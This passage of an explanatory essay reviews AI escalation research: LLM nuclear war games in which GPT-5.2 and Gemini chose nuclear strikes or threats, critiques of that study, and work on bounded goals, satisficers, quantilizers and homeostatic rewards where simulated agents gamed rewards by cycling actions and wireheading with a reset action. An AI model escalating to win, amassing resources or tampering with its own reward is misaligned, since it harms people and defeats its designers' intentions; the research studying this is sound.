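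On each turn, each player chose one of 30 actions without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The program scored each action from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The player with the higher-scoring action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a 5-point lead in territory won the game outright.

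| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action score without a deadline | Average action score with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

(The wins exclude games between copies of the same model.)

GPT-5.2 changed most. Without a deadline, it usually stayed restrained while losing territory. In every game with a deadline, it crossed the score that Payne sets for tactical nuclear use. On the final turn of a 15-turn contest for minerals, it reasoned that it was behind and had no turns left to recover. It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright.

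### Whether losing caused the escalation

These last-minute reversals are the clearest sign in any of the simulations that a losing position led a model to escalate. GPT-5.2 cited its position in its written reasoning, and it escalated when it had no other way to avoid defeat. But losing alone was not enough to make this model escalate sharply. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, one side slowly lost territory for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

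The deadline may not explain the whole difference, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, both sides were told that whoever hesitated would face annihilation, and in another, that defeat meant the destruction of their government. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in the first, on turn 4 of 15. It reasoned that its chance to strike first was closing and cited its opponent's repeated nuclear warnings, so fear of an attack is a likelier cause than a lost position.

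The models also escalated when they weren't losing. Claude won all six of its no-deadline games against other models, and Payne attributes this to steady escalation. The lead switched between players in many games, which makes it hard to tell whether the models were responding to losing or just tended to choose aggressive actions.

The scoring rule also complicates the comparison. A player is usually behind because its recent actions scored lower than its opponent's. Even a player that chose at random would tend to move up after a run of unusually mild actions, which could look like a response to losing. Payne reports that players behind by at least half a point improved their position on 57 of 108 turns, about half. A better test would start the same model in the same scenario, ahead in some games and behind in others. All of Payne's games started level or with a deficit of only 0.3 points.

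Threats rarely made the other side back down. After an action at the level of tactical nuclear use or above, the opponent moved to a lower level 18 per cent of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14 per cent by another. The remaining cases include opponents who stayed at the same level and opponents who moved up, so the figures don't show how often one side's escalation drove the other's.

### Objections to reading the games as predictions

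Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, a figure widely repeated in news coverage. It counts any game in which at least one side took an action scored at 450 or more. That range includes two types of action that threaten a strategic strike, as well as actual nuclear attacks. Individual actions in this range were much less common. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that even the most aggressive model chose them at most 11 per cent of the time.

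The critique objects mainly to the simulated accidents. Once a player took a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing the action with one that was one to three steps more severe. These accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action. Payne discloses this, but his totals still count both wars as actions by GPT-5.2.

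The rules also gave the models little reason to concede. No model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, even when losing. Payne suggests that training may make surrender hard for models to learn, or that they treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation. The scoring rule is a simpler explanation, because a player that conceded would normally lose territory to an opponent that did not. Some scenarios also included a warning that the player would lose its allies if it backed down.

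Nuclear attacks carried only a small penalty in the game. If both sides used tactical weapons, each lost roughly 23 per cent of its conventional forces per turn. The score did not include civilian deaths or the ruin of either country, which a real leader would have to consider. As with the commander whose units carried too small a penalty, the scoring may explain the result as much as the player's own tendencies do.

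League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, changed the game and got a different result. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. At first the players set their own goals, and they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

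Red escalated after receiving a new goal, so its escalation is not evidence of a response to losing. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may matter more than a model's disposition. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players could write any move they liked, whereas Payne's players chose from a list. They acknowledge not knowing which difference mattered.

Training text offers another explanation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published work on nuclear strategy contains far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also tend to overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. A model that learned from such text might escalate in a fictional crisis even if it has no bias towards escalation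 in other tasks.

Panda and Reddie also argue that games between language models provide data about the models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. Payne's results are limited even as evidence about models, because they come from 21 games and newer versions have since replaced the ones tested. The change in GPT-5.2's behavior is still relevant to anyone testing a model as a military adviser, because GPT-5.2 would have looked consistently restrained in tests without a deadline.

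## Whether a limited goal stops escalation

Asking an agent for a fixed amount of something, instead of as much as possible, may not prevent escalation, because it limits the result but not necessarily the effort. A martingale bettor wants a profit of only one unit but may have to stake 512 units to get it.

### An agent that keeps checking

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a modest goal could lead a very capable AI system to take over vast resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it still gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by stopping. The agent therefore turns most of the available resources into equipment for its goal, which Bostrom calls "infrastructure profusion".

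Suppose an agent has made its paperclips but has a 20 per cent chance of having miscounted. Each check has a 90 per cent chance of finding and correcting a mistake, so it cuts the chance of error tenfold. The chance of success rises from 80 per cent to 98, then 99.8, then 99.98. An agent that maximises this chance always has a reason to check again, because the figure never reaches 100, while an agent that needs only 99.9 per cent stops after three checks.

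The paperclip agent adds effort because it is still unsure, not because it has lost. The Hugging Face agents that could already produce correct flags were in a similar position.

### What the argument needs

Bostrom's argument needs an agent that maximises the probability of success, resources that cost it nothing and a task that never ends.

Even a tiny penalty for using resources changes the outcome. If success is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.001 per check, the agent stops after three checks, because the third adds 0.0018 to the chance of success and the fourth would add only 0.00018. If the penalty is a millionth, the agent stops after six. Each tenfold cut in the penalty therefore adds just one check, whereas it more than triples the best force for the commander fighting a fixed opponent, because extra checks lose their value much faster than extra units do.

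Other useful work can replace a penalty on checking. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* describes an agent that keeps testing, and keeps acquiring resources for its tests, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. If the agent could gain 0.001 utility by spending the same time on a second goal, it would again stop after three checks. This works only while time or materials are scarce, because an agent with unlimited resources could pursue the second goal and keep checking the first.

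A deadline also ends the checking if the goal specifies when to count the paperclips. If the count is at noon, an agent that finishes at eleven and needs ten minutes for each check can make six checks in a row before the count. Nothing it does afterwards can change the result. The notes to *Superintelligence 12* similarly suggest that short time horizons and goals that need few resources make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable. An instruction to make the paperclips "as soon as possible" does not end the checking, because the agent could make them quickly and then check them forever.

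A deadline limits time but not resources, so an agent could still run a thousand checks at once before noon. A deadline can even encourage escalation, as one seemed to do when GPT-5.2 was losing Payne's war games.

The remaining assumption is that the agent maximises its goal. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training almost never produces a model that fully does so. The model may be unable to represent the best policy, its training data cover only part of the world, and training stops before it finds the best solution. An agent trained to make ten paperclips might therefore count them once and stop, because that was usual in training. This is only limited reassurance, because Maier and colleagues also argue that the gap between what developers want and what a model does can become dangerous as training optimises the model more strongly.

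### Settling for good enough

A designer can also build an agent that accepts a good enough option instead of searching for the best one, as a maximiser does. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing".

A definition of "good enough" has to include how confident the agent must be. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent that values every paperclip equally and has a target of 9. It is satisfied once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. A maximiser that values only the first ten paperclips would not make more than ten either, but it would keep recounting them, because it prefers a 99 per cent chance of having ten to a 90 per cent chance.

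*A Little Puzzle about Termination* suggests that a confidence threshold might not solve the problem, because an agent told to be 99.9 per cent sure could never be certain that it was, and so might keep checking its own confidence instead. This is a problem only if the agent has to verify its confidence. A program can compare its current estimate with 0.999 and stop when the estimate is higher, although it may stop too early if the estimate is wrong.

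A threshold that the agent cannot reach is a more serious problem. If a faulty sensor leaves a 1 per cent chance of error that no check can remove, an agent that needs 99.9 per cent confidence will keep checking without ever reaching it. An evolutionary program has the same problem when it cannot reach its target success rate. A satisficer therefore also needs to be allowed to stop before it reaches its threshold.

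*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises another objection, which is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising can be a very effective way to reach a threshold. For example, one plan makes ten paperclips and stops, with a 99.95 per cent chance of success. Another builds a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible, with a 99.99 per cent chance of producing at least ten. Both plans pass a threshold of 99.9 per cent, so the threshold gives no reason to prefer the first.

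This shows that a satisficer may be indifferent to building a maximiser, not that it would prefer to. A designer could tell it to choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources, but the total would have to include everything the new machine uses. Otherwise handing over the job could appear to use few resources, just as extra subagents did not count against Moonshot's limit when they worked alongside a slower one.

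### Choosing from what people ordinarily do

In a 2016 workshop paper, the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random from the better part of a set of ordinary actions. The designer first specifies how likely each action is, for example from records of what people do. The quantilizer then ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps only the best fraction, q, so if q is 0.1, it chooses from the best tenth of ordinary behaviour.

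This limits how often it can choose any particular action. Let D(a) be the ordinary probability of action a. The quantilizer drops all but the best fraction q of this probability, then multiplies what is left by 1/q so that the total is 1 again. Its own probability of choosing the action, Q(a), therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

If the action causes harm h(a), which is never negative, multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

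Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. If people take a disastrous action once in 10,000 choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most once in 1,000, while a maximiser would take it every time if it scored best.

The same bound applies to a commander's forces, because the number of units is never negative. If human officers send 80 units on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 sends at most 800 on average. If no officer sends more than 500, the quantilizer never does either, even when units are free. It is also unlikely to build a maximiser if people rarely build one, which is MIRI's answer to the objection to satisficers.

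### Where quantilizers fail

A quantilizer's safety depends on the behaviour it starts from. If ordinary actions carry a 5 per cent risk of disaster, the bound for q = 0.1 allows a risk of 50 per cent. MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which matters here because escalation usually takes many steps.

Suppose people double their stake after one loss in ten, and doubling ranks highest because it offers the best chance of recovering the money. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then doubles after every loss. Over ten losses in a row, a person who decided afresh each time would have a one in 10 billion chance of doubling every time, while the quantilizer would always do so. Each bet satisfies the bound, but the factors of ten multiply. A quantilizer that chose among whole plans of play would apply the factor only once, so its chance of doubling after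 all ten losses would be at most one in a billion.

The bound also fails if harm can be negative, meaning that some actions have benefits the agent's score leaves out. Suppose half of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, so the average harm is zero. If the harmful half scores better, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only from that half, so its expected harm is 100. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that quantilizers have no useful guarantee when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, a case in which only imitating people has one.

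Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. A car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right, a hopping robot had to move forward but earned reward for leaning, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise these rewards exploited the flaws in all three tasks. Quantilizers, which learned from recordings of people, did better at the intended tasks.

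But plain imitation of people also avoided much of the trouble. Quantilizers clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The mathematical guarantee applied only in pinball, so it did not predict where quantilizers would help most. *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in 2024, describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

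### Rewards for staying near a set point

Quantilizers limit which actions an agent takes, but a designer can also change the reward so that too much is as bad as too little. A thermostat and the body's temperature regulation both work towards a set point in this way, and researchers call such rewards homeostatic. In the simplest version, an agent with a set point of 100 units loses the square of its distance from 100. It loses 100 points with 110 units and 10,000 points with 200, so it has no reason to add units beyond 100.

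Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö have proposed tests in simple grid worlds that emphasise homeostatic and other bounded goals. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) cites their work for the idea that such goals reduce the incentive for extreme actions, then tests whether a bounded reward is safe from exploitation.

Metoyer's agents had three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew at every step up to a maximum of 1 and fell when the agent did the matching activity. The agent's "drive" was the sum of the squares of its needs, and its reward at each step was the decrease in drive. Reducing a need from 0.5 to 0 therefore earned 0.25. If the need then grew back to 0.5, the agent lost 0.25, and reducing it to 0 again only recovered the loss.

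Because of this, the most an agent could earn from its needs in an episode was its starting drive of 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. It earned a separate reward for solving the task. In the main task, DoorKey, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps.

### When agents cycled and when they did not

Some agents learned to drop the key and pick it up again repeatedly to relieve the need to pick things up. More agents did this when the needs grew faster. In DoorKey, none of 20 agents cycled persistently when a need took 160 steps to grow from empty to full, but 4 of 20 did at 60 steps, 9 at 40 and 18 at 30.

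The reward did not favour endless cycling. In recorded episodes with the fastest-growing needs, cycling kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, so the agents lost between 1.27 and 1.54 points per episode from their needs. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a way to solve the task that earned more than any agent could earn without solving it, so the agents had failed to learn the best policy.

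Cycling also depended on the training method. Metoyer used PPO with normalisation, which rescales the learning signal within each batch, much as GRPO does when it divides by the standard deviation. Without normalisation, no agent with the homeostatic reward cycled in DoorKey, but all 20 agents given a fixed bonus for every pick-up or door change cycled, averaging about 297 pick-ups per episode. This suggests that the bound gave some protection, but not with every training setup.

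In a second task, KeyCorridor, Metoyer predicted that 12 of 20 agents would cycle when the needs grew fastest, but none were cycling by the end of training. Many had picked up the key repeatedly early on, then stopped and solved the task. It is unclear why the DoorKey agents did not do the same. Metoyer had suspected that they settled into cycling before they first found the goal, but 10 of 20 agents still cycled when they were started in the goal room early in training, compared with 9 of 20 when they were not.

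A shortcut did much more damage than cycling. When Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs to zero, only 2 of 80 agents solved DoorKey, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, the number fell from 20 of 20 to none. Researchers call this kind of tampering with one's own reward "wireheading". The best policy was to use the reset once or twice and then solve the task, but these agents collected 93 to 96 per cent of the reward available from their needs and almost no other reward.

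The agents had not learned to press the reset action as often as possible. An agent choosing among its seven actions at random would press it on 14 per cent of steps, and in DoorKey the typical rate ranged from 6 to 27 per cent, depending on the setup. Their other choices also remained close to random. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that almost any behaviour kept the needs low once the reset was available, leaving the agents little signal from which to learn the task.

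The agents were small networks in two simple grid worlds, and Metoyer notes that the data don't bear directly on training language models. In DoorKey, a penalty for using the reset action solved the problem if it was large enough. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 agents solved the task, and with 0.1 all 20 did.
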